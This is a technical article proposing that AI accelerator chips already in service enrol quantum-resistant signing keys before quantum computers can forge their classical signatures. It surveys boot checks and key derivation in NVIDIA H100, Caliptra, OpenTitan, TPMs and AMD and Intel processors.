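# Enrolling post-quantum device keys on chips already in service before quantum computers can forge their signatures

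## The proposal and the cryptography behind it

Post-quantum enrolment is a proposed way to keep chips identifiable after quantum computers can forge today's digital signatures. A chip already in service would generate a second signing key that no known quantum algorithm can break, and certify it with its current key. The chip's owner or maker would then record the certificate in a way that lets anyone prove its date years later. The proposal mainly concerns processors in AI data centres, because their makers usually put an identity key into the silicon at the factory and cannot change it afterwards.

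NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many AI data centres use, is a good example. NVIDIA publishes only an overview of the chip's security design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from driver code, intercepted messages and patents. Signatures on the H100 are used to check whether the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product and whether its firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware) is allowed to run. Cloud customers depend on both checks. Red Hat (2026) lists them as separate features for developers: the GPU checks its firmware before the operating system can communicate with it, and the user can confirm that the GPU is authentic.

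### Signatures, certificates and booting

A public-key signature scheme uses a private key to make signatures and a matching public key to check them, so a chip can share its public key freely. The H100 uses elliptic-curve keys, in which the private key is a large secret number $d$ and the public key is the point $Q = dG$. Here $G$ is a fixed point on a published curve, and $dG$ means $G$ added to itself $d$ times. Computing $Q$ from $d$ takes a fraction of a second, but no ordinary computer can recover $d$ from $Q$ in any useful time. RSA, an older scheme, has the same asymmetry. Its public key contains the product $n = pq$ of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can compute the private key.

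A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to its owner, and certificates form a chain when the key in one signs the next. The H100's chain has five certificates: NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate, one for the chip model, one for the "provisioner" that signs for individual chips, one for the chip's own identity, and one for its attestation key, which signs reports. NVIDIA burns the private identity key into fuses during manufacture, and according to Gu and colleagues only one security processor on the chip can read it. In the proposal, this is the old key, the RSA or elliptic-curve key that a chip uses to prove its identity today. The verifier (the person or program that decides whether to trust the chip) uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a tampered driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate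 in the chain.

The chip checks its firmware every time it starts, a process called secure boot. The first code to run is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and nobody can update. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, that piece checks the one after it, and startup halts if any check fails. As Ruiloba Portilla points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025), secure boot needs no secret on the chip, only a public key that nobody can overwrite. The chip does need a secret to prove its identity, and anyone who extracts that secret can forge the chip's reports.

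Chips also compute a cryptographic hash of firmware or settings, called a measurement, before they take effect. A hash function condenses any input to a short string, and with a good one nobody can find two inputs that give the same string. In *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) distinguish secure boot, which stops code that fails its check, from measured boot, which records what ran without stopping anything.

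Attestation lets a remote verifier check the measurements. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing the number and the measurements. The number prevents an attacker from replaying a report made before the chip was tampered with. An H100 report has 64 measurement records. The verifier compares them with reference values, the published measurements of genuine firmware, which come in signed files with their own certificate chain.

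### What a quantum computer breaks

Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, computes the private key from the public key. It works because a quantum computer can efficiently find the step at which a function repeats. For an elliptic-curve key the function is $f(a,b) = aG + bQ$. Since $Q = dG$,

$$f(a+d,\; b-1) = aG + dG + bQ - Q = f(a,b),$$

so the function repeats with the step $(d, -1)$, and the step contains the private key. For RSA the function is $a^x \bmod n$, whose period usually gives away the factors of $n$ after a few tries. Nothing has to leak from the chip. The public key sits in a certificate that the chip gives to any verifier who asks, and the fuses can stay sealed.

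The harm depends on which key the attacker obtains. An attacker with one H100's identity key can impersonate that chip. An attacker with NVIDIA's provisioner key can issue certificates for chips that never existed, and an attacker with the firmware-signing key could get malicious firmware through secure boot on every chip that trusts that key.

Hash functions have no such repeating step to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which searches $N$ possibilities in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, report that Grover's algorithm cuts the cipher AES-128 from 128 bits of security to 64, while Shor's cuts RSA and elliptic curves to zero. Halving the bits matters little if one starts with enough of them. Guessing a 256-bit secret still takes about $2^{128}$ quantum steps, or about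 $3 \times 10^{38}$, and splitting the search among many quantum computers helps much less than it would with ordinary ones. For finding two inputs with the same hash, D'Onghia and Lioy report that known quantum attacks barely improve on classical ones. They still recommend the longer hashes SHA-384 or SHA-512 for measurements, a precaution that seems to add little work.

The main replacement signature scheme is ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. It rests on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that Shor's algorithm does not solve. Another scheme, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. Both take more space than elliptic-curve schemes. *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, 2026) gives 1,312 bytes for the smallest ML-DSA public key and 2,420 for a signature, against 32 and 64 for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve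 scheme. SLH-DSA has tiny public keys, but its signatures start at 7,856 bytes. According to *Zirah* (2026), a paper on a hardware signing device, NIST's transition report of October 2026 deprecates the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035.

### Deriving a secret from the firmware

The difference between signatures and hashes matters so much here because a chip can use hashes to tie a secret to its firmware. The standard method is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The chip starts from a device secret $S_0$, a random value in its fuses. At each stage of the start, the running code computes the secret for the next stage:

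$$S_{i+1} = \mathrm{KDF}\big(S_i,\; H(F_{i+1})\big)$$

Here $F_{i+1}$ is the next piece of firmware, $H$ is a hash function and KDF is a key-derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a new secret from which they cannot be recovered. Designers commonly build the KDF from a hash too. Google's *Android Profile for DICE*, for example, permits HKDF, a widely used hash-based KDF. Each stage erases its secret before it hands over control, so no code after the boot ROM can read $S_0$.

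Take two toy firmware images. Image A is the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and image B is the same text with a full stop at the end. Their SHA-256 hashes begin `d7a8fbb3` and `ef537f25`. On one and the same chip the boot ROM therefore computes

$$S_A = \mathrm{KDF}(S_0, \texttt{d7a8fbb3}\ldots), \qquad S_B = \mathrm{KDF}(S_0, \texttt{ef537f25}\ldots),$$

and the two results have no usable relation to each other. Image B receives $S_B$ and cannot work out $S_A$, because for that it would need $S_0$. A second chip running image A gets yet another secret, since its fuses hold a different $S_0$.

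This calculation doesn't use signatures. If somebody forges the manufacturer's signature on image B, secure boot will let B run, but B still receives only $S_B$. The drawback is that a legitimate bug fix also changes the secret.

The H100 already does something similar. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU derives its attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, although the implementation is proprietary and they had to infer much of it from outside. A chip with a suitable secret needs little more to generate a post-quantum key. ML-DSA generates its whole key pair from a short seed, which a DICE secret could supply. Reddy recommends that small devices store their identity keys as seeds to save space.

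### The four steps and their order

The proposal is then simple to state.

1. **Generate.** The chip generates the new key, a quantum-resistant signing key, and keeps the private half inside.
2. **Certify.** The old key signs a statement that contains the new public key.
3. **Record.** Somebody enters the statement in a registry, meaning a list kept by a party that others must trust, or in a transparency log, a public append-only list in which outsiders can detect changes to old entries.
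4. **Rely on it later.** Once old signatures have become forgeable, the chip signs its attestations with the new key. The verifier accepts them because the record shows that enrolment happened early enough.

Keeping the private key inside the device is harder than it sounds. The *Zirah* paper describes an earlier board on which a secure chip guarded the classical key while an ordinary microcontroller stored the post-quantum one. The microcontroller's readout protection was still at its factory setting, and a debugger copied the ML-DSA key from its memory. The copied key then made valid signatures without the device. Enrolling a key that can be copied this way would achieve nothing, however good its certificate.

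The order of the steps matters because of the forgery date, the day on which someone, perhaps secretly, can first forge the classical signatures concerned. Suppose that in 2040, after that date, a verifier receives a statement that a new key belongs to a certain H100, with a valid signature from the old key. If the chip signed it in 2027, the statement is good evidence. But a forger could have computed the old private key in 2039, generated a "new key" on a laptop, signed the same sort of statement and dated it 2027. Both signatures would pass verification, so the verifier needs separate proof that the statement existed before the forgery date. A timestamp with an RSA signature is not enough, because the forger could forge that too.

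Published accounts differ on whether quantum computers threaten past signatures. In *Guidance for Migration to Composite, Dual, or PQC Authentication* (2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Reddy argues that a quantum computer endangers only new authentications. D'Onghia and Lioy warn that attackers can collect signatures now and attack them once the machines exist. These claims can both be right, because the risk depends on when a verifier first checks the signature. A verifier who checked a signature in 2027 and recorded the result loses nothing later. If quantum computers can forge such signatures by 2040, someone who first sees it then has no reason to believe it. Enrolment is meant to let the later verifier rely on the earlier check.

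Reddy adds that whoever first builds a capable quantum computer may keep it secret, so the date when forgery becomes possible may pass unnoticed. Reddy also points out that post-quantum certificates protect no one while verifiers still accept classical certificates alone, because a forger will present a classical one. The proposal therefore needs a closing date, after which verifiers refuse new enrolments that rest only on an old key.

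### Who would use it

Customers of confidential computing have the most immediate use for post-quantum enrolment. They send private data or models to somebody else's GPU, which is supposed to keep the cloud operator out, and they rely on attestation to check that the GPU is real. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* observes that operators control their vendors, supply chains and deployments, while customers see little of any of this. A fleet owner that watched its chips arrive could therefore enrol them partly using its own delivery records, but a customer has to rely on signatures. NVIDIA already sells its attestation services to both groups, for anything from one GPU to a global fleet.

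Export control is another use of device keys. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine a scheme in which servers at known places send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. They also want a central registry of chips. Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip as a stronger check. Both this check and the timing scheme fail once someone can compute the chip's private key, because any computer at the approved address could then answer while the real chip worked elsewhere.

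Chip location checks are close to becoming routine. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. In mid-November the US Senate was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location checks, in its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

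Proposals for international agreements on AI rely even more heavily on attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers chips that must run certain firmware continuously. One of its methods for checking this is to demand attestations at random times, with a short deadline for the answer. Such an agreement might well have to remain in force after the chips' old keys stop being secure.

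### How much of it exists

Nobody appears to have published the four steps as a single design for AI accelerators, and no chip maker has announced a programme to carry them out. The combined design is an inference from parts that exist separately. Reddy's IETF draft covers two methods related to the certifying step. In one, a classical root key signs a post-quantum root. In the other, one identity holds a classical and a post-quantum certificate with an explicit link between them. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of an open-source chip design, allows a chip to sign its own identity certificate, which a verifier checks against a trustworthy device registry.

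The closest research is *Device Boot-up Security Restoration with Post-Quantum Split-key KEM*, a 2025 poster by Ahola, Ekberg and Sovio of Huawei. It proposes shipping devices that run on classical keys but carry enough post-quantum material to migrate later. It assumes an attacker who has already broken the classical cryptography and read the secrets on the device, so the repair depends on half of a key that the user keeps elsewhere. The scheme therefore restores security after signatures can be forged, whereas enrolment takes place before then. The protocol also has to run in the boot ROM, which rules out chips that left the factory without it.

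Phones are ahead in practice. According to Google's *Security for the Quantum Era*, Google is adding ML-DSA to the start-up check of the operating system in Android 17 and has begun to move remote attestation to post-quantum certificate chains. DICE measurements are on the roadmap. The announcement doesn't describe using an old device key to certify a new one, or keeping a dated public record of the result.

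## Sorting chips by what can be enrolled

Whether a chip can go through the four steps depends on choices its designers made years before it shipped. Some chips lock their device secret inside hardware that can only do elliptic-curve cryptography. Others hand a derived secret to any firmware with a valid RSA signature, which is a bad place for a key that has to outlive RSA. Anyone planning an enrolment can sort chip models with four questions:

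1. Which signature algorithm does the boot ROM check?
2. Does updatable firmware have access to a secret unique to the chip?
3. Does that secret depend on the exact code, on the code's signer or version, or on neither?
4. Can the firmware run a post-quantum signature scheme?

The boot ROM is the first thing to check when sorting chips, because no update can change it. After the forgery date, a ROM will start forged firmware if it checks only RSA or ECDSA signatures, but not if it also requires a hash-based signature. The ROM checks only the first piece of firmware. Firmware checks the later pieces, and the manufacturer can often update those checks to use a quantum-resistant algorithm.

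Enrolment has to reach a chip in service as a firmware update, so the firmware needs access to a secret on the chip. This secret must be the same at every start, different on every chip and unknown to anyone outside. Some hardware lets firmware read such a value, but other hardware lets firmware use it only in fixed operations, such as ECDSA signing, which don't directly help to make an ML-DSA key.

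The question about code is which firmware can obtain the secret. Exact-code binding allows only firmware with one particular hash, as in the DICE calculation above. Signer or version binding allows any firmware with an accepted signer or version number. One chip can offer both. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* has each stage derive one secret for attestation and another for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only the same device can read it later. The attestation secret depends on the code's hash. The sealing secret leaves the hash out so that an update doesn't lock owners out of their data. It relies instead on inputs that change less often, such as a one-byte value for whether the device is in normal, debug or recovery mode. On a chip that follows this profile, whoever writes the enrolment firmware has to choose between the two secrets, and that choice determines how far the new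 key can be trusted.

Whether a chip can run ML-DSA depends mostly on its memory. The scheme uses a matrix of polynomials, each with 256 four-byte coefficients. The smallest version has a 4 × 4 matrix, which takes 16 KiB, and the largest, ML-DSA-87, has an 8 × 7 matrix, which takes 56 KiB. Firmware can save space by recomputing the matrix piece by piece, but this makes signing slower. Reddy's IETF draft on constrained devices lists working memory, flash storage and computing power as the usual limits. A data-centre chip that signs only occasional attestations can sign slowly, so working memory is the limit to check.

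### Caliptra before version 2

The most complete information is available for Caliptra, because its designers publish both the hardware and the firmware. It is an open-source security block that chip makers build into larger processors. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established it in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The version 1.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is meant for server processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. Its threat model excludes quantum attacks, with a note that this exclusion will soon be removed.

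All the block's identity keys use the elliptic curve P-384. The boot ROM derives the main one from a 384-bit secret in the fuses, and the chip maker certifies its public half at the factory. Only the boot ROM can use this key, and it does so to certify the next key in a chain that ends with the firmware's own keys.

The boot ROM always checks an ECDSA signature on the firmware, using the same curve. A one-bit fuse sets whether it also requires a signature under LMS (Leighton-Micali signatures), a scheme that relies only on hash functions. An LMS public key commits to a tree of one-time keys, and each signature uses up one of them. Caliptra's trees have 15 levels, so each tree allows $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ signatures. The manufacturer can have 32 trees, which together allow about a million signatures and should cover any plausible number of firmware releases.

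This fuse can be programmed in the field, so a chip that shipped with classical boot can move to quantum-resistant boot without new silicon. That probably makes the fuse the most valuable detail in the design for enrolment. The move works only if the chip maker planned for it. The factory burns in a single hash that covers the maker's ECDSA and LMS public keys together, so the LMS keys it covers must be real, and the maker must sign every firmware release with both schemes. The maker also decides who may authorise burning fuses.

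Burning the fuse may also change the hash. According to the CHIPS Alliance boot ROM specification for version 1.0, the ROM includes the LMS keys in its hash calculation "if LMS verification is enabled". Read literally, this would give different hashes with the fuse on and off, and only one could match the factory value. The wording may just be loose. Since burning the fuse is irreversible, it would be sensible to test this on one chip before burning the fuse across a fleet.

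An owner should burn the LMS fuse before enrolling the chip, because burning it afterwards would change the keys that Caliptra derives for firmware and could cut the chip off from its new key. The boot ROM measures the fuse setting along with its other policy settings, and Caliptra mixes these measurements into the keys. A verifier can confirm the setting, because the certificate for the first firmware stage contains a hash that covers it.

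LMS protects only Caliptra's own firmware. The rest of the processor starts from the chip maker's separate ROM, which gives Caliptra a measurement of the first main firmware before running it. Each piece of firmware then measures the next. In version 1.0, Caliptra can check signatures for the main processor only with ECDSA. Antmicro's *Versioning*, a page of Caliptra documentation, lists a command, available from version 1.1, for checking LMS signatures. On a chip whose maker doesn't use that command, forged main firmware might well start, but Caliptra would already hold its measurement.

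### Can Caliptra's firmware get a seed?

Caliptra 1.x uses exact-code binding. The boot ROM mixes a hash of the first firmware stage into that stage's secret, and the first stage does the same for the runtime firmware, which handles requests once the chip is running. The difficulty is that firmware can't read these secrets, because they are stored in a key vault, a set of 32 hardware registers that the block's processor can neither read nor write.

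Firmware uses the vault by naming a register and an operation. The hardware copies the secret into the right cryptographic engine, runs the operation and clears the copy. CHIPS Alliance lists five uses for a vault entry: the key for HMAC (a keyed hash), the message for HMAC, the input to a hash, an elliptic-curve private key, and the seed for one. When an HMAC key comes from the vault, firmware can't read the result either and can only send it back to the vault. Version 1.x has no ML-DSA engine, so post-quantum software can't directly use a vault secret or an HMAC of one.

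Antmicro lists a feature in version 1.2 of the firmware that exports a derived secret, but the feature appears to give the caller only a reference to the secret and keep the bytes in the vault. I infer this from the accompanying commands, which sign with the exported secret under ECDSA and revoke the secret's "handle".

There does appear to be an indirect route. Firmware has to be able to read elliptic-curve *public* keys, because it puts them into certificates. It could derive an extra P-384 key pair from a vault secret, keep the public key $Q$ to itself, and compute

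$$\text{seed} = H(\text{label} \,\|\, Q),$$

where the label is a fixed text that reserves the result for this purpose. Caliptra generates keys deterministically, so the seed would be the same at every start. An attacker who never sees $Q$ has nothing to run Shor's algorithm on. Hashing an ECDSA signature by the chip's *published* attestation key would be a mistake, because a quantum computer could recover that private key and repeat the calculation.

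CHIPS Alliance doesn't describe using public keys this way, so this is an inference from the hardware's documented behaviour and needs a cryptographer's review. The approach also loses some of the vault's protection, because the ML-DSA seed would sit in ordinary firmware memory, where a software bug could leak it.

Memory looks sufficient but tight. The block has 128 KiB for instructions and 128 KiB for data, and the existing firmware already needs some of each. The full ML-DSA-87 matrix would take up almost half of the data memory, so using a smaller version or computing the matrix in pieces seems more realistic. Delivering the new code should be easier, because Antmicro lists the 1.2 runtime firmware as compatible with 1.0 and 1.1 hardware, so chip makers can already add new functions to older chips.

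Caliptra 2.x mostly removes the need for enrolment. Its boot ROM requires an elliptic-curve signature together with either an LMS or ML-DSA signature, and the firmware format has no purely classical option. The CHIPS Alliance specification for the 2.1 boot ROM includes operations that generate ML-DSA-87 keys from seeds in the vault and sign with them, so firmware never has to handle the seed. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) already list "Quantum Resilient DICE" for version 2.0. Older chips can't get these features, because the 2.0 firmware runs only on 2.0 hardware.

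It can be hard to find out which version of Caliptra a product contains. Bryankel reports broad adoption since version 1.0 but names no chips. An owner would have to ask the manufacturer or read the chip's certificates. Version 1.0 includes "Caliptra 1.0" in the names of its keys there.

### OpenTitan and TPMs

OpenTitan, the open-source chip design from the previous section, is a simpler candidate. Its boot ROM can require both an elliptic-curve signature and one under SPHINCS+, the hash-based scheme that became SLH-DSA. Its identity keys still use elliptic curves.

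OpenTitan also avoids the problem with Caliptra's vault. According to OpenTitan, its key manager, the hardware that holds the chip's root secrets, generates keys both for software to use and for direct delivery to other hardware engines, bypassing software. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* explains that software never has access to the internal secrets that the key manager passes from one boot stage to the next. Firmware can get a separate output derived from those secrets with KMAC, a keyed hash. This output is 256 bits long, the same length as an ML-DSA seed. Software supplies some of the inputs to the derivation, so how strict the binding is depends partly on what the early firmware provides.

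TPMs (Trusted Platform Modules) are small security chips that hold keys for a whole computer. Infineon's OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672, released in 2022, protects its firmware updates with XMSS, a hash-based scheme similar to LMS, but the key that identifies the TPM is a conventional RSA or elliptic-curve key. This combination is right for enrolment, but the owner can't load code onto a TPM, so Infineon would have to supply the post-quantum firmware.

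The bigger limitation is that a TPM identifies only itself. If somebody moves a GPU to another server, the TPM on the old motherboard will still respond correctly. The same applies to an OpenTitan chip mounted beside an accelerator on the board. Enrolling either chip would help identify the server but could not replace a key inside the accelerator.

### NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which Blackwell followed. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how both generations start. The FSP is a small processor inside the GPU that boots from ROM when the power comes on. The driver on the host computer then sends it the location of the next firmware stage, called FMC, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3072 public key and an RSA-3072 signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts FMC, which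 then checks and starts GSP-RM, the firmware that manages the GPU.

The public key comes from the driver, which an attacker may control, so the FSP must compare it with something trustworthy inside the chip. Otherwise, the chip would accept firmware that anybody had signed with their own key. The kernel developers don't document this comparison.

They do document that the FSP has finished its own secure boot before the message arrives, so the RSA-3072 check may not be the first signature check on the chip. Gu and colleagues report that the FSP's boot ROM authenticates the FSP's firmware. On some boards an external controller, Microchip's CEC1736, also checks it. Neither account names the algorithm. If the ROM requires a hash-based signature, NVIDIA might be able to update the FSP's firmware to require one for FMC too. If the ROM accepts only RSA or ECDSA, a forger can replace the FSP's firmware,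 along with any improvement made to it. The cautious assumption is that the first check also uses a classical algorithm.

A stronger check in the external controller would provide only limited protection. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip by inserting hardware on the connection to the firmware's memory.

The H100's attestation key depends partly on firmware measurements, but Gu and colleagues don't list them, so it is unclear how much of the firmware the key is bound to. GSP-RM ships with NVIDIA's driver and changes with driver releases. If the key derivation covers GSP-RM, a driver update could give the GPU a different attestation key. If the derivation stops at FMC, GSP-RM can change while the key stays the same, and the exact-code binding protects only the early part of the boot.

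It is also unclear which firmware can access a secret. NVIDIA assigned attestation to the FSP in a conference talk, but to another processor, SEC2, in its patents. Gu and colleagues reasonably treat this as unimportant for their analysis, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. For enrolment, however, the choice of processor determines which firmware NVIDIA would have to change and affects whether that firmware could read a seed or only request signatures.

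Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. GSP-RM runs from the GPU's own memory, and the cards that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 GB of it. The security processors have much less memory, but neither account gives the sizes.

The evidence about the attestation key comes only from the H100. Even Blackwell's boot sequence is not quite settled. The kernel developers say it does not involve SEC2, whereas Gu and colleagues infer from driver code that SEC2 can start the GPU's management processor from Blackwell onwards. Both could be true of different Blackwell models. Either way, it would be unsafe to assume that Blackwell binds its attestation key as the H100 does.

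### AMD and Intel processors

Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing needs both a GPU and a protected virtual machine on the host, which relies on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. A customer must therefore check two attestations, one for the GPU and one for the host processor, and enrolling a post-quantum key for the GPU does not enroll one for the processor.

AMD's server processors sign attestation reports with a P-384 key called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. The processor derives it from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its security firmware and microcode. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. Intel's equivalent is the Provisioning Certification Key, a P-256 key that depends on a secret in the processor and on security version numbers. It certifies the key that signs the reports.

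Version binding is convenient in normal operation. When a manufacturer fixes a serious bug, it raises the version number, and verifiers can reject the keys of older versions. A minor fix can keep the same number and key. But version binding depends on only the manufacturer being able to produce firmware with a given version number. On a processor whose boot checks use classical signatures, that stops being true on the forgery date.

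These keys belong to server processors. AMD's Instinct AI accelerators may derive their keys differently.

### Rubin and other recent accelerators

It is unclear which group Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, belongs in. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection between its chips. This protects data in transit, but VentureBeat doesn't report which signature algorithms the boot ROM and identity keys use. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but that doesn't show which version Rubin contains, if any.

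The name of a confidential-computing feature is a poor guide to whether a recent accelerator can enroll a post-quantum key. A maker can answer the four questions in a few lines without revealing any secret: which algorithm each step of the boot uses, which inputs go into each derived key, which firmware can use that key, and how much memory that firmware has. Large buyers are in a good position to ask for these answers before they sign a contract.

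### The three classes

The boot check and the binding together sort chips into three classes. Whether a chip can make a new key at all depends on the other two questions, about its access to a secret and its ability to run ML-DSA. A chip that can't make a new key can only get an identity record, which is a dated entry that ties its old public key to facts such as its serial number and owner.

The H100's place in the table is provisional, because NVIDIA hasn't published the first boot check or the full list of measurements. The table leaves out Blackwell and Rubin for lack of evidence about their identity keys, and Caliptra 2.x because it can make post-quantum keys without enrolment.

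| Class | Value of enrolment | Designs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant boot, classical identity | Best candidates, since a forged RSA or ECDSA signature isn't enough to start firmware | Caliptra 1.x with the LMS fuse burnt, if firmware can obtain a seed indirectly; OpenTitan with its SPHINCS+ check switched on; Infineon's SLB 9672, which identifies only itself |
| Classical boot, exact-code keys | Partial benefit, since forged firmware can start but receives a different key | Caliptra 1.x with ECDSA checks only, under the same condition; NVIDIA H100, provisionally |
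| Classical boot, signer or version binding, or none | Identity records only, since forged firmware may receive the same key | AMD and Intel server processors with version-dependent keys, where the boot checks are classical |

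## Generating the new key on the chip

A chip with a usable device secret and enough memory can either derive its new private key from that secret each time it starts, or generate the key once at random and store it encrypted. Derivation suits most AI chips better because there is no stored key to lose.

### Deriving the key at every start

Derivation takes four steps:

1. The boot ROM reads the device secret $S_0$ from the fuses.
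2. Each boot stage computes the next stage's secret, as in DICE, until the stage that will hold the new key has its own secret $S_i$.
3. That stage mixes $S_i$ with a fixed label to get a 32-byte seed, $\xi = \mathrm{KDF}(S_i, \text{label})$.
4. ML-DSA's key-generation algorithm turns $\xi$ into a key pair.

The label identifies what the seed is for. *ACE-GF* (Wang, 2026), a scheme for deriving many keys from one root secret, builds each label from an algorithm name, a purpose and a number. A different label gives an unrelated key, so a chip could derive a replacement key by changing only the number. If the firmware joins the parts directly, "sign1" with "23" and "sign12" with "3" both become "sign123", and two purposes share a key. To prevent this, Wang suggests putting each part's length in front of it.

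In step 4, ML-DSA hashes $\xi$ into a public seed $\rho$ and a secret one. It expands $\rho$ into a matrix $A$, expands the secret seed into two vectors $s_1$ and $s_2$ with very small coefficients, and computes

$$t = A s_1 + s_2 \pmod{8{,}380{,}417}.$$

Without $s_2$, anyone could find $s_1$ by solving linear equations, but the small errors in $s_2$ make the problem hard. The public key consists of $\rho$ and the top 10 of the 23 bits of each coefficient in $t$. In ML-DSA-87, $t$ has $8 \times 256$ coefficients, so the public key takes $32 + 2{,}560 = 2{,}592$ bytes.

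The same seed always gives the same key pair, so a small chip can store only the 32-byte seed instead of the full 4,896-byte ML-DSA-87 private key. Reddy notes that the ML-DSA standard allows this, and that key generation takes less computation than in other post-quantum schemes. The seed needs as much protection as the private key.

The device secret must also be long enough to resist guessing. An attacker who knows the firmware can guess values of $S_0$ and compare the results with the public key, and Grover's algorithm finds a 128-bit secret in about $2^{64}$ steps. Wang adds that an attacker who needs to break only one of $U$ targets, no matter which, needs about $\sqrt{U}$ times fewer steps. For a million chips, that is 1,000 times fewer, or about $2^{54}$ instead of $2^{64}$. A 256-bit secret would still take about $2^{118}$ steps, so 256 bits is a sensible minimum.

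### Storing a random key

A chip that stores its key draws the 32-byte seed from its random-number generator, encrypts it under a wrapping key derived from the stage secret, and writes the result to flash memory or the host's disk. At each start it decrypts the seed and regenerates the key pair. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), an ML-DSA design for aircraft electronics, takes this general approach, with hardware that generates and seals its own keys. Reddy recommends encrypting an ML-DSA-87 seed for export with AES-256, entirely inside the cryptographic module.

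If somebody wipes the disk, the chip loses its new key, and after the closing date it can't enrol another. Owners can safely keep several copies of the encrypted seed, since only that chip can decrypt it. Reddy also recommends planning for backup and recovery in case the hardware fails. That is sensible for most keys, but a device key that works in a second chip no longer identifies either chip.

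The random-number generator must also work on the day of enrolment. *Zirah*, the hardware signer from the first section, tests its noise source before generating a key. During assembly, these tests caught real faults, including a 36.4-volt supply where the limit was 20 volts. An undetected fault could leave a whole batch of chips with guessable keys.

The advantage of storing the seed is that it doesn't depend on the firmware. During an update, an early boot stage could decrypt the seed with the old firmware's wrapping key and re-encrypt it for the new firmware, so the chip would keep its identity. Re-encrypting the seed this way would be only as safe as the check that approves the new firmware.

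### Why the new key must not come from the old one

The old private key is already secret, unique and on the chip, so a designer might be tempted to derive the new seed from it. This would defeat the whole exercise. Suppose the old private key is $d = \mathrm{KDF}(S, \text{old label})$, and compare two ways of making the new seed:

$$\xi_{\text{bad}} = \mathrm{KDF}(d, \text{new label}), \qquad \xi_{\text{good}} = \mathrm{KDF}(S, \text{new label}).$$

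An attacker reads the old public key from the chip's certificate and computes $d$ with Shor's algorithm. The KDF and the label aren't secret, so the attacker can then calculate $\xi_{\text{bad}}$ and generate the new private key on a laptop, without breaking ML-DSA.

With $\xi_{\text{good}}$, the old and new keys are both derived one-way from the same secret $S$. The attacker still learns $d$, but would have to invert the KDF to recover $S$, and Shor's algorithm doesn't help with that. Wang argues that keys with different labels stay independent even if an attacker knows one of them completely, provided the KDF's outputs are indistinguishable from random.

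*ACE-GF* describes two ways to bring an existing key, such as an ECDSA key that controls blockchain assets, into its scheme. One encrypts the existing key under a wrapping key derived from the root, so losing the existing key does not harm the others. The other, an optional helper, makes the mistake of using the existing key as the root. Wang warns that exposing the existing key would then expose the root and everything derived from it, and excludes the helper from the security analysis. A quantum computer could recover an ECDSA private key from its published public key, and so expose the root.

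The H100 may have the same problem. Gu and colleagues report a fused identity key and a fused secret from which the attestation key is derived. The two may be the same value, which NVIDIA could confirm or rule out. If they are the same, a quantum attacker could compute every key that the GPU derives from that value. Mixing in firmware measurements wouldn't help, because anyone with the firmware can calculate them. If the fuses also hold a separate random secret, the H100 can make a proper sibling key.

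Generating the seed randomly doesn't avoid the problem, because the key that encrypts the seed also needs a source. If that key is derived from $d$, an attacker who recovers $d$ needs only a copy of the encrypted seed, which may be stored on the host's disk.

A badly derived key can still have a valid certificate and produce signatures that verify, so a buyer can discover the mistake only from the firmware's source code or the maker's documentation. It's worth asking for one of these before enrolling a fleet.

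### Which firmware can use the key

The designer also has to decide which firmware may obtain the seed. DICE as described above gives exact-code binding. Replacing the code's hash with the signer's public key or a version number gives signer or version binding:

$$S_{i+1} = \mathrm{KDF}(S_i, \text{signer or version}).$$

The key then survives routine updates, but its safety depends on firmware signatures that quantum computers are expected to be able to forge. With exact-code binding, each change to the code produces a new key that needs a new certificate, so a device whose relevant firmware is updated monthly would need a new certificate every month.

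A key in an early boot stage has to be replaced less often. Each stage's secret depends on all the updatable firmware up to and including that stage, but not on anything later. The first updatable stage is usually small and seldom changes, so a key there might last for years while the larger firmware after it changes freely. The code in that stage should be close to final at enrolment, because even a minor bug fix would produce a different key.

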